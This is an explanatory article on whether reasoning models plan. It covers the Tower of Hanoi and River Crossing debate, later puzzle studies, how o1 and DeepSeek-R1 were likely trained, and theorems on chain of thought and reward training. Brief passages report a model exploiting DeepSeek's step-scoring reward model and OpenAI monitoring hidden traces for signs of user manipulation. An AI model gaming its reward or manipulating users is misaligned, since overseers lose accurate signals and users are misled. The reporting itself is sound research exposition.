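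Skeptics welcomed the paper. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi with a program in 1957. It also conceded that many people fail with eight disks too, which weakens the argument.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply, credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its strongest point is that some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Apple kept the boat at three seats while adding pairs, which makes the puzzle unsolvable with more than five pairs, and the models received zero marks for failing to solve those versions. Lawsen also objected that the Blocks World prompt asked for a shortest solution, a much harder task than the one the grader checked.

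The argument about output length is weaker. At roughly ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, as Lawsen's corrected version acknowledges, but most models' accuracy had collapsed before 9. An 8-disk solution takes only about 2,500 tokens. Lawsen falls back on the claim that models choose to stop early, and one model did write that it was cutting the list short to keep it from getting too long. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always got it right, in a small number of trials. But that program is a textbook exercise, so writing it shows that a model knows the algorithm, which was not in dispute.

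In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the river-crossing puzzles that had no solution and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They kept their conclusion because the first illegal move comes early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, whereas a model that ran out of tokens would go wrong near the end. Random sampling of tokens did not cause the failures either, since DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse with sampling switched off.

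The steep drop in accuracy on Tower of Hanoi is poor evidence of a threshold beyond which reasoning breaks down, because a constant error rate per move would also produce it. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle, would solve 73% of 5-disk towers, 28% of 7-disk towers, 8% of 8-disk towers and fewer than 1% of 9-disk towers, since each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. However, a 1% error rate cannot explain regular failure on an 11-move River Crossing problem.

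### Follow-up tests

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. So that output length wouldn't limit the model, they asked for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position reached so far. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of it working in dialogue began to have trouble at only four. They mostly followed the rules but moved disks back and forth without making progress.

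On River Crossing, by contrast, difficulty did not depend on the length of the solution. When tested only on solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat, in up to 200 moves, but had trouble with four and five pairs in a three-seat boat. A four-seat boat allows a simple shuttle that works for any number of pairs, while a three-seat boat leaves very few safe crossings to choose from.

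In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had a program keep track of the disks, block illegal moves and report the new position after every move. Performance collapsed on even smaller puzzles than it had without this help, which suggests that losing track of the disks was not the only cause of failure. The models also ran in loops, often repeating the moves they had made on an earlier visit to the same position. However, the study tested only Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking and DeepSeek-V3.1, and ran each configuration once. It provides little evidence about reasoning models, for which Su, Marques and colleagues only suggest that something similar might happen.

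*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gives the most detailed account of where newer models go wrong. Pushkin and Abbé put an optimal strategy into the prompt and asked for one move at a time, together with the resulting position, so the model did not have to plan or remember anything. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's errors were rare and evenly spread, at most 8% on any step. A program can correct errors of this kind by voting, which means asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used voting on a 20-disk tower, which takes just over a million moves, with a separate call to the model for each move.

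On Checker Jumping, almost every step was easy, but a few were very hard. With 12 or more checkers a side, o4-mini got some steps wrong more than half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, set to low reasoning effort, reached that point at 15. Voting doesn't help on those steps because it confirms the wrong answer. The errors arose when a checker joined a long row of the same color. o4-mini tended to write the row one checker short, and GPT-5.2 tended to write it one too long. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would remove the problem, but did not test this.

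Asking GPT-5.2 for eight moves instead of one helped on the hard steps. It might get a position wrong when it started there but right when it started a few moves earlier. By combining these overlapping predictions, Pushkin and Abbé got it to solve the puzzle with 17 checkers a side, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of runs. In Apple's study, the models' accuracy had collapsed at four a side. The comparison favors GPT-5.2, which had the strategy in its prompt and a program to combine its answers. Still, the obstacle in these experiments was counting identical letters, which has little to do with planning.

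### The position at the end of 2026

The models in Apple's study date from early 2025 or before, and current models have different limits. Even recent papers can test older models. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, published in October 2026, gives a negative verdict on planning by language models, but it tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, neither of which is a recent reasoning model.

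More recent models still fail when puzzles get larger. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles such as Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and the Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy was high at small sizes and then dropped abruptly, often by more than 50%. The researchers interpret the abrupt drop as a sign of brittle pattern matching and expect genuine reasoning to decline gradually. But their own formula for long solutions, which calculates the chance of success as the accuracy per step raised to the number of steps, also implies a steep drop for a reasoner whose accuracy per step stays constant.

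The study by Corrêa and colleagues remains the newest broad test of leading models on PDDL planning problems. No comparable test of models released in the second half of 2026 appears to be public, so the score of 245 is best read as a lower bound on what current models can do.

Related tests give some indication of how newer models perform. *PlanBench-XL* (2026), despite its name, tests how well agents find and call software tools over many turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 77%, and most other models scored below 60%. ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games released in March 2026, is further from classical planning because the player has to discover the rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% on it, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. ARC Prize, which created the test, reports in *Analyzing GPT-5.5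 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that Opus 4.7 settled too soon on a wrong theory of the game, and that GPT-5.5 often found the right idea but didn't turn it into a plan.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, from the second half of 2026, has since taken a wide lead. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that models have now solved six of the 25 public games, and that Opus 5 rewrote a game as algebra and derived equations for the game's reflections, which testers had not seen before. Working out unknown rules was the models' weak point a few months earlier, but they are evidently improving at it fast.

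### What the pattern suggests about mechanism

Reasoning models do best on problems they can solve by repeating one routine, such as Spanner, Childsnack, the four-seat boat, and Blocksworld with the table-first procedure. A model has to find or recall the routine and then carry it out for hundreds of steps without losing track. GPT-4 failed to carry out the routine even when it was given in the prompt. Much of the progress since then could therefore come from more careful execution, without any new ability to compare alternatives.

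*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion for smaller models with public weights. It tested eleven models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on 1,040 questions about parts of planning. Some questions concern a single step, such as which actions are legal now or what a given action changes. Others concern all possible futures, such as whether a fact can ever become true, or which facts must hold at some point in every plan that works. A statistical analysis found that two separate abilities explain the results better than one, and that strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in the other. Longer reasoning and larger models improved the ability to answer single-step questions but barely changed the ability to answer questions about all possible futures.

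Huang and colleagues also gave the models files for tracking their search as a search program would, recording positions still to explore, positions visited and dead ends. Eight models could use these files, and seven of them did no better overall than with ordinary written reasoning. It is unknown whether the same holds for models as strong as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Some results are hard to reconcile with the view that these models merely execute a known procedure. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved a third of the Sokoban problems, which have no obvious routine to follow, and beat every planner in Floortile. Shojaee and colleagues also extracted each complete solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote in its reasoning and ran it through a simulator. On easy puzzles, the correct solution tended to come early, and the model then wrote wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, wrong solutions came first and the correct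 one appeared late. A model merely executing such a procedure would not need to write several different solutions to the same puzzle.

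## What is known of how o1 works, and the explanations proposed

OpenAI has not disclosed o1's training method, training problems or size, so outsiders have to rely on the announcement, a later OpenAI paper about programming contests, and remarks by staff.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI's announcement of o1 includes two graphs of the model's accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students. In one, accuracy rises with the amount of reinforcement learning, and in the other with the computation o1 uses for each answer. Both graphs show computation on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy requires several times more computation. With one attempt per problem, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the 2024 exam, o1-preview 44.6% and the finished o1 74.4%.

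Some of the higher scores in the announcement depend on a procedure outside the model. o1 scored 74.4% without one, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a separate scoring function ranked 1,000 answers.

OpenAI hides o1's reasoning traces and shows users a summary. Its stated reasons include user experience, competitive advantage, and being able to monitor the traces, for instance for signs that a model is manipulating the user. Monitoring works only if the model can write its reasoning without restriction, so OpenAI does not train the traces to comply with its policies. The company published a few traces in full, including one in which o1-preview deciphers a coded sentence. The model tests and drops several anagrams and letter substitutions before working out that each pair of letters stands for the letter midway between them in the alphabet. This looks a good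 deal like search, though OpenAI chose the example.

Three OpenAI researchers answered questions about o1 in a talk in October 2024. Ahmed El-Kishky said that when the model thinks, it spends computation "exploring within the context itself", where the context is the text available to the model. Asked whether new training data could explain the improvement, Giambattista Parascandolo said the same data would not have worked as well without the new algorithm. He gave no figures, so the data may still account for part of the gain.

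Hongyu Ren said that o1-mini went through the same kind of reinforcement learning, but its earlier training emphasized reasoning data, possibly leaving it with less general knowledge. This might explain why o1-mini did worse than Llama on plain Blocksworld but much better on the disguised version, where background knowledge about blocks helps little.

### Whether a separate search program runs

When Valmeekam and colleagues published their first o1 results, they guessed that o1 resembled AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo used neural networks to propose moves and judge positions, and a search program to explore many continuations before choosing a move. Much of AlphaGo's strength came from the search. Noam Brown, one of o1's developers, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* that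 AlphaGo took about 30 seconds over a move and was noticeably weaker than top humans if it had to move instantly.

In the version Valmeekam and colleagues imagined, the moves are chains of thought. During training, the system would learn a value Q(s, a) for each possible move, which is the final reward it can expect if it continues the text so far, s, with the piece of reasoning a. Before answering, it might refine these values with rollouts, which means continuing from a given point to the end several times and checking the results.

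In Sussman's anomaly, for example, one piece of reasoning might propose clearing C off A first, and another might propose stacking B on C first. The system would write ten continuations of each. If eight continuations of the first and only three of the second ended in a good plan, it would start by clearing C. A learned scorer would have to judge the plans, because nobody supplies the correct answer at that stage.

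Valmeekam and colleagues labeled all this speculation, but OpenAI's statements support the part about training. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese said the o models are still "just" large language models, but trained with true reinforcement learning.

The statements suggest that o1 does not run a search program while it answers. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Brown contrasts AlphaGo's tree search, which suited Go but not poker, with o1's more general way of using extra time. His colleague Hunter Lightman had doubted that a model that only predicts one token after another would ever backtrack, until he read traces in which the model wrote that something was wrong and that it should take a step back. Brown says the team had discussed how to build in such behavior, but it appeared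 "almost emergently" once the model could think for longer.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) provides stronger evidence, because it describes a procedure outside the model that the company did build. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI trained o1 further on programming to produce o1-ioi. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. A hand-designed procedure then ran them on 256 test inputs, grouped the programs whose outputs agreed, scored the groups and submitted at most 50 programs per problem. This earned 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for submitting 50 programs chosen at random.

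The paper presents this procedure as an addition to o1, which suggests that o1 did not already contain something similar. The next model, o3, scored 395.64 with a far simpler selection rule. During training, o3 had developed its own way of checking a fast program, by writing a slow but simple one and comparing their outputs. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* also reports that OpenAI had not trained o1-preview to execute code, so o1-preview is unlikely to have solved PlanBench problems by writing a planner and running it.

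All of these statements come from OpenAI, and none explicitly rules out a search program running behind o1-preview. Still, some outsiders who had suspected one later decided that o1 works without it. Nathan Lambert, who trains language models at the Allen Institute for AI, first proposed that o1 conducts a shallow search in which a verifier picks each next step. He later argued in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* that all the searching happens during reinforcement learning, and that o1 then writes one long chain of thought.

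Lambert also shows that OpenAI could have made the graph of accuracy against thinking time without a search program that has an adjustable limit on computation. It could have had o1 answer each question many times, sorted the answers by length and plotted the accuracy for each length.

How OpenAI trained o1 is more open. *o1 a technical primer* sets out four possibilities, following a talk by Rush and Ritter:

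- The model makes many attempts, and OpenAI trains it to reproduce the successful ones.
- A second model scores each step of the reasoning, and those scores serve as rewards.
- A search program guides the model's attempts during training, as in AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero.
- OpenAI assembles traces that contain a mistake followed by its correction, and trains the model on them.

Rush thought rewards for individual steps were the most likely explanation. According to the primer, the explanation based on assembled traces is unlikely, because OpenAI's staff say that error correction emerged without anyone designing it. Even if a search program guided the training, o1 would not need one afterward, because the model could have learned to directly write what the program used to find.

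### DeepSeek-R1 as the open comparison

DeepSeek published both its method and its model. It began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text, and trained it by reward without any example solutions. The result was R1-Zero. In each training step, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. A program rewarded correct final answers, and also rewarded the model for placing its reasoning between the required markers. As in the earlier Blocksworld example, the algorithm compared each attempt with the average for the same question, but it also divided the difference by the standard deviation:

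A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the reward for one attempt, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the rewards of all 16 attempts. If 4 of the 16 are correct and a correct answer earns one point, each correct attempt gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one gets A = −0.58, so training makes the correct attempts more likely.

If all 16 attempts fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question, so the base model must already succeed sometimes. Because A applies to the whole attempt, training reinforces a pointless detour in a correct attempt as much as the step that solved the problem.

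Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew steadily longer. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" appeared five to seven times as often, and treats a sudden rise in "wait" as a sign of a new way of reasoning. But these are raw counts, and longer traces contain more of most words. The rise in "wait" came after about step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both trace length and accuracy jumped. Some of the apparent change in reasoning may reflect the higher limit.

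R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages:

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Base model, then training by reward | 77.9% |
| R1, stage 1 | Base model, then fine-tuning on thousands of readable traces | 59.0% |
| R1, stage 2 | Training by reward, with a bonus for keeping to one language | 74.0% |
| R1, stage 3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 selected examples, some unrelated to reasoning | 78.1% |
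| R1, final | Training by reward, partly for answers that people prefer | 79.8% |

The final model scores only about two points higher on AIME than R1-Zero. The later training stages mainly made its output easier to read and the model more useful for ordinary requests.

DeepSeek had also tried two of the more elaborate methods that outsiders suspected o1 used. The first was a model that scores individual reasoning steps. Steps were hard to define and to check, and the model being trained learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes. The second was Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used. DeepSeek had the model break its answers into parts, used a second model to score how promising the partial answers were, and trained both models on the results. But text can continue in far more ways than a board game. Limiting the number of continuations left the search stuck on mediocre answers, and the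 scoring model was hard to train well enough to guide the search.

A model can reach o1's level in mathematics without an external search program, as R1 does. DeepSeek lists o1 at 79.2% on AIME, slightly below R1. A model can also improve greatly at planning without such a program, since R1 far outscored GPT-4.1 on the competition problems set by Corrêa and colleagues. DeepSeek says the problems it rewarded were in mathematics, coding and logic, so much of R1's planning ability presumably carried over from those.

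None of this shows how OpenAI built o1, because different methods can produce similar scores. DeepSeek gives no figures for its failed attempts and warns that they do not prove the methods unworkable, so OpenAI may have succeeded with them. DeepSeek also found that tree search can help a model after training, and that taking a majority vote among R1's answers raised its AIME score to 86.7%.

R1 is also an imperfect test of whether training by reward creates new abilities, because DeepSeek-V3-Base was already trained on a great deal of worked mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. To exclude the influence of o1, DeepSeek applied its method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released the month before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version Qwen2-Math-7B's makers had tuned to follow instructions. In earlier attempts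 with two other small models, however, the answers grew longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate.

### Eight explanations

Five of the proposed explanations concern what a model does while it answers. The simplest is that a longer trace gives the model more steps of computation. In the October talk, Parascandolo described reasoning in general as the ability to turn computing time into better performance.

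Others hold that the trace contains a search, in which the model writes down alternatives, judges them and returns to an earlier point when one fails, all within a single text. El-Kishky's description of o1 fits this, and *DeepSeek-R1* uses the term "in-context search". A more modest proposal is that the model keeps better track of the state and checks its own steps, which would help even if it followed a fixed routine and never considered an alternative. The University of Texas study proposed this explanation for o1-preview.

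Another possible explanation is that, while working on a disguised problem, a model builds up a representation of it in its activations, in which "craves" comes to play the role that "on" plays in ordinary Blocksworld. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on such internal changes. One study it describes found that the early layers of reasoning models encode how complex a problem is, and that the models adjust how much they reflect accordingly.

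Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to calling the traces reasoning. They accept that writing extra tokens improves the answers, but see little evidence that the text leads logically to the answer. They speculate that the tokens serve as a "scaffold" that helps the model arrive at solutions. A more extreme version of this view, which they do not argue for, is that extra tokens help regardless of their content.

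The remaining three explanations concern where the ability came from. Lambert and DeepSeek emphasize exploration during training by reward, in which the model finds strategies that no human example would have taught it. Hu and colleagues report an opposing view from Yue and colleagues, who found that base models catch up with reasoning models when given enough attempts at each problem. If so, training by reward would only bring out abilities that the base model already had. Venhoff and colleagues, also covered in the survey, argue similarly that reasoning models learn when to use skills they already have.

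Finally, the models may recall familiar problems. Valmeekam and colleagues saw this "approximate retrieval" in earlier models, and the newer models' training may have included many more planning problems. The survey cites a related finding by Palod and colleagues that the length of a trace often reflects how close a problem is to the training data and is a poor measure of its difficulty.

Each explanation implies something that an experiment could contradict:

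| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| More steps of computation | Cutting the trace short lowers accuracy, most of all on problems that need many steps |
| Search written out in the trace | Among problems with equally long plans, those with more dead ends produce more abandoned attempts in the trace |
| State tracking and self-verification | Earlier models come close to reasoning models when a program reports the state and flags illegal actions |
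| Internal representations that adapt | Activations for disguised actions come to resemble those for the plain ones, and altering them alters the plan |
| Extra tokens, whatever they say | Replacing the trace with irrelevant text of the same length leaves accuracy unchanged |
| Exploration during training by reward | The trained model solves problems that its base model never solves, however many attempts it gets |
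| Release of existing abilities | The base model, given enough attempts, solves nearly everything the trained model does |
| Recall of familiar problems | Accuracy collapses in domains with new rules, even when the problems are easy |

Most of these explanations can be true together. A model might have learned through exploration in training to write down the state after every action. On a Blocksworld problem, it might then recall the table-first procedure and avoid mistakes by tracking the state as it carries the procedure out. Exploration, state tracking and recall would all have contributed, and the trace would contain no search. More computation is compatible with nearly all the other explanations in the table, since search and checking both take extra steps.

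The explanations conflict on two points. First, if irrelevant text works as well as the original trace, the answer cannot come from a search or a record of the state written in that trace. Second, they disagree about whether the base model can solve the problems when it gets enough attempts, although the result may differ from one kind of problem to another. Hu and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the findings on this second point. In some controlled experiments, training by reward produced abilities that carried over to new kinds of problem, but only if supervised fine-tuning had first taught the model the individual skills involved. In planning, the individual skill might be applying one action correctly, and training by reward might then teach the model to combine many such steps into a plan.

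## Mathematical results on written steps and on training by reward

Theorists have studied two of the proposed explanations. Some theorems concern the extra computation a model gains by writing down intermediate results, and others concern what training by reward can teach it that imitating examples cannot.

### Fixed depth and written steps

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position collect information from earlier positions, and a small network then processes that information. All positions go through a layer at the same time, and the number of layers stays the same however long the input is. A calculation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer, so the number of layers limits how long a chain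 of dependent calculations can be before the model produces its next token.

Writing a token gets around this limit because the token is fed back into the first layer, and the next pass can build on it. With a fixed number of layers, the longest possible chain of dependent calculations grows in proportion to the number of tokens written.

Theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. AC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and reasonable (polynomial) size can solve for inputs of any length. TC⁰ also allows gates that detect whether most of their inputs are 1. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth that answers immediately can solve only problems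 in AC⁰ if it stores its numbers with a fixed number of digits. This rules out even determining whether a long string contains an odd or even number of 1s. If the number of digits can grow slowly with the length of the input, the limit is TC⁰.

Their main theorem describes what written steps add:

SIZE[T(n)] ⊆ CoT[T(n), log n, 1]

A transformer of fixed depth and fixed precision can solve any problem that circuits with about T(n) gates can solve on inputs of length n, if it writes about T(n) steps and represents each token with a list of about log n numbers. In the proof, the transformer writes one token at each step, giving the value of one gate. For example, to evaluate the circuit "x₂ and not x₁" with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model first writes 1, the value of "not x₁". It then uses attention to retrieve that 1 and x₂, and writes 1 again, the value of the whole expression. The same method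 works for circuits of any depth.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, obtained a similar result by comparing transformers with Turing machines, the standard theoretical model of a computer:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

Here CoT(t(n)) contains the problems that some transformer solves with about t(n) written steps. It includes everything a Turing machine can do in t(n) steps of its own, and nothing that requires more than about t(n) + log n cells of memory. In the proof, each token records what the Turing machine has just changed on its tape. When the model needs the current content of a cell, attention looks up the most recent change to it. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that an ordinary computer can simulate the transformer in time of about t(n)² + n². The power of the model therefore depends on how fast the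 trace grows with the problem:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems solvable with about log n cells of memory |
| About n | Anything a Turing machine does in n steps, such as following a machine with finitely many states |
| About n² | Also whether one node of a directed graph can be reached from another |
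| Any polynomial number | Exactly the class P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A very short trace adds almost nothing because a circuit can test every possible version of it in parallel and keep the consistent one, without computing the tokens in order. Ten tokens that can each be 0 or 1, for example, have only 1,024 combinations.

The content of the tokens matters too. In the paper that introduced chain-of-thought prompting, a model that wrote only a row of dots did no better than one that answered directly. Li and colleagues point out that their theory explains this, because a dot carries no result from one pass to the next. The theorems therefore don't support the idea that extra tokens help regardless of their content.

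### A state-tracking example

Suppose five cards lie in a row, in the order A B C D E, and the model receives a list of shuffles.

| Shuffle | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Swap the first and second cards | B A C D E |
| Move the last card to the front | E B A C D |
| Swap the second and fifth cards | E D A C B |

A model that writes the right-hand column needs only the previous row and the next shuffle at each step. A model that answers at once has to combine all the shuffles inside its layers. It can do some of this in parallel, by merging neighboring shuffles into one, then merging the results, and so on. A thousand shuffles take about ten such rounds and a million take about twenty, so any fixed number of layers eventually falls short. No known shortcut avoids this with five or more cards, and most theorists believe that none exists. (In technical terms, they believe that TC⁰ is smaller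 than a class called NC¹.)

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this task. Without written steps, the models mostly stayed at about 20%, the accuracy expected from guessing one card in five. With written steps, they could solve it. To test whether the written orders helped merely by giving the model more to learn from, the researchers also trained a model to predict the same intermediate orders without being able to read them back before answering. It did much worse than the model with written steps, especially when it had few layers, so the advantage came largely from using the intermediate results. Without written steps, adding a list of numbers and taking the remainder after division by 7 was much easier than the card task, since a model can add the numbers in any order.

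### Why Blocksworld needs less depth than the cards

In Blocksworld, "Stack B on C" always moves B onto C, whereas in the card example, "Swap the first and second cards" moves different cards depending on what happened before. By the rule for actions given at the start, a fact is true after a legal sequence if the last action to affect it made it true, so a model can find B by looking up the last action that moved it. It can do this for every block at once, in a fixed number of layers, and can check in the same way whether each action was legal. The card example therefore does not show that earlier models lost track of the blocks because they had too few layers.

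GPT-4 nevertheless got only 31.8% of PlanBench's state-tracking questions right. The limit on depth doesn't explain that result, partly because the problems were short. Their plans had at most 16 actions, and even 16 card shuffles take only four rounds of merging.

A plan is also a series of written steps. In the table-first procedure, choosing the next action requires looking up only a few facts, such as whether the hand is empty and which blocks are clear. A transformer could in principle write a correct plan this way without reasoning first, even for a large problem.

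Extra steps help when the next action depends on a longer chain of facts. Gupta and Nau's more careful procedure leaves a block alone if it is already in its final position. A block is in its final position only if every block below it is too, so the model has to check the tower down to the table. Sokoban is harder still, because the model may have to work through several possible sequences of later moves to find out whether a push is safe.

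### The difficulty of planning in general

The theorems can also be compared with the difficulty of planning itself. STRIPS is an older name for the kind of planning problem described at the start. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether such a problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and a PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any of them. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) note in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* that this holds even when no action has more than two preconditions.

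Planning is difficult because n facts can combine into 2ⁿ states, and a plan may have to pass through a large share of them. The Tower of Hanoi, for example, has a short description but exponentially long solutions.

Blocksworld is much easier, unless the task is to find a shortest plan. Gupta and Nau (1991) showed in *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning* that finding a shortest plan is NP-hard even when the goal specifies the position of every block.

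| Task | Difficulty | Would a polynomial number of written steps be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Find any valid Blocksworld plan | Easy; at most 4m actions for m blocks | Yes |
| Find a shortest Blocksworld plan | NP-hard | Only if P = NP |
| Decide whether an arbitrary planning problem has a plan | PSPACE-complete | Only if P = PSPACE |

Almost no theorist expects either equality to hold. If neither does, no transformer can solve every planning problem with a trace of reasonable length, however well its developers train it. But this limit applies to the worst cases, and a benchmark may contain few of them. Reasoning models could keep improving on typical problems for a long time without reaching this limit.

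### Why written steps are not the whole answer

Earlier models could also write steps, but this helped them very little. GPT-4 solved only eight more of the 600 plain Blocksworld problems when it wrote down the state after every action. That format includes at least one written state per action, which is more than the table-first procedure requires, so GPT-4 had enough steps but could not use them reliably.

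The proofs choose the transformer's internal numbers by hand, so, as Merrill and Sabharwal warn, they don't show that a model can learn to use intermediate steps effectively. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest studying whether reinforcement learning might help. The constructions are also somewhat idealized. Merrill and Sabharwal assume a simplified form of attention and a modified way of rescaling numbers between layers, while Li and colleagues allow a different transformer for every input length. The theorems do establish that a model without written steps has a limit that more training cannot remove. Explaining the difference between GPT-4 and o1 requires examining how training affects a model's use of those steps.

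### Planning as finding a path

Most theoretical work on training models to plan concerns a much simpler task. *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) treats planning as finding a path through a graph, where each node is a state and each edge is an action that leads from one state to another. Blocksworld with four blocks becomes a graph with 73 nodes, one for each arrangement.

The model trains on lines of text such as "s t s a b c t", which name the starting node s, the target t and then a path from one to the other. In a test, it receives only "s t" and has to write the path without ever having been given the graph itself.

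A program can always produce a legal path by moving, at each node, to a neighbor from which the target can still be reached. This requires an adjacency table, which records which nodes are neighbors, and a reachability table, which records which nodes can reach which others. Wang and colleagues proved that a transformer with a single layer can store both. Its attention locates the target and retrieves the matching row of the reachability table, and the small network after it supplies the current node's row of the adjacency table. A node that appears in both rows gets the highest score as the next step.

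Next-token training leaves the tables incomplete. The model learns that node k leads to target t only if k came after the first node in some training path to t. If one training path shows that H leads to C and another shows that C leads to G, then H also leads to G, but training doesn't add that entry to the table. In experiments with graphs of 100 to 500 nodes, the models did much worse on routes that required joining several pieces of training paths, even with six layers.

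The paper calls this a fundamental limitation of transformer architectures, which seems too strong because its own discussion traces the problem to the training objective. A model that filled in the missing entries would fit its training text less well. The Blocksworld experiment doesn't test this weakness, because no test pair required that kind of joining. The model trained on 80% of the pairs of arrangements and reached nearly 100% accuracy on the rest.

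### Imitation as counting

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same task to compare supervised fine-tuning with training by reward. The analysis assumes that the model chooses the next node based only on the target and the current node. Inspection of the paper's small models largely supports this assumption, because most of their attention went to the target.

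Let N(i, j, k) be the number of times in the training data that a path with target i went from node j to node k. Their Theorem 3.1 gives the probabilities that supervised fine-tuning leads to when it fits the data as well as possible:

P(next = k | target i, current j) = N(i, j, k) / (sum of N(i, j, k′) over all k′)

Suppose node C has edges to D, E and F, which all lead to the target G. The training data contain eight paths to G through C and none through H.

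| Target | Current node | Next node | Count | Probability after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | C | D | 6 | 75% |
| G | C | E | 2 | 25% |
| G | C | F | 0 | 0% |
| G | H | any | 0 | undetermined |

The model learns to avoid F, a good step, because it appears in no example. It also prefers D to E three to one, only because D was more common in the data. For H, the sum in the formula is zero and the theorem allows any answer.

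Wang and colleagues summarize this as memorization of which nodes occur together. That fits the first three rows, but the outcome in the last row is less certain than the summary suggests. A real network combines what it learned about H's neighbors with what it learned about G, rather than storing a separate answer for each pair of target and current node. It may therefore pick C correctly, because the training paths included steps from H to C on the way to other targets, and paths to G that passed through C. *ALPINE* reports good accuracy in such cases. The difficulty arises one node earlier, at a neighbor of H, where nothing the model learned favors moving to H because no training path to G included H.

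### Training by reward as imitation of successes

Policy gradient is the basic form of the training by reward described earlier. Theorem 4.1 shows that its simplest version, with a reward of 1 for a correct path and 0 for any other, minimizes the same quantity as supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct attempts. This is because that quantity is a sum over attempts, and multiplying each attempt's term by its reward removes the wrong attempts and leaves the correct ones unchanged.

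In this setting, any advantage of reward for teaching planning must therefore come from the training data, which the model keeps producing as it improves. Suppose that, on its way from some node B to G, the model happens to reach H. It guesses C, continues to D and arrives at G. The attempt earns a reward, so the model now trains on the step from H to C with target G. That step was missing from the original examples, and it adds the first count to the undetermined row of the table.

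Exploration helps less with F. A model fine-tuned to the theoretical optimum would give F zero probability and never try it. In practice, training ends before that point, so F keeps a small probability.

Unlike this version, DeepSeek's formula for R1 subtracts the average reward, which also makes wrong attempts less likely. But subtracting a constant doesn't change the direction of the update when averaged over many attempts at one question, so the equivalence should hold approximately for R1 as well.

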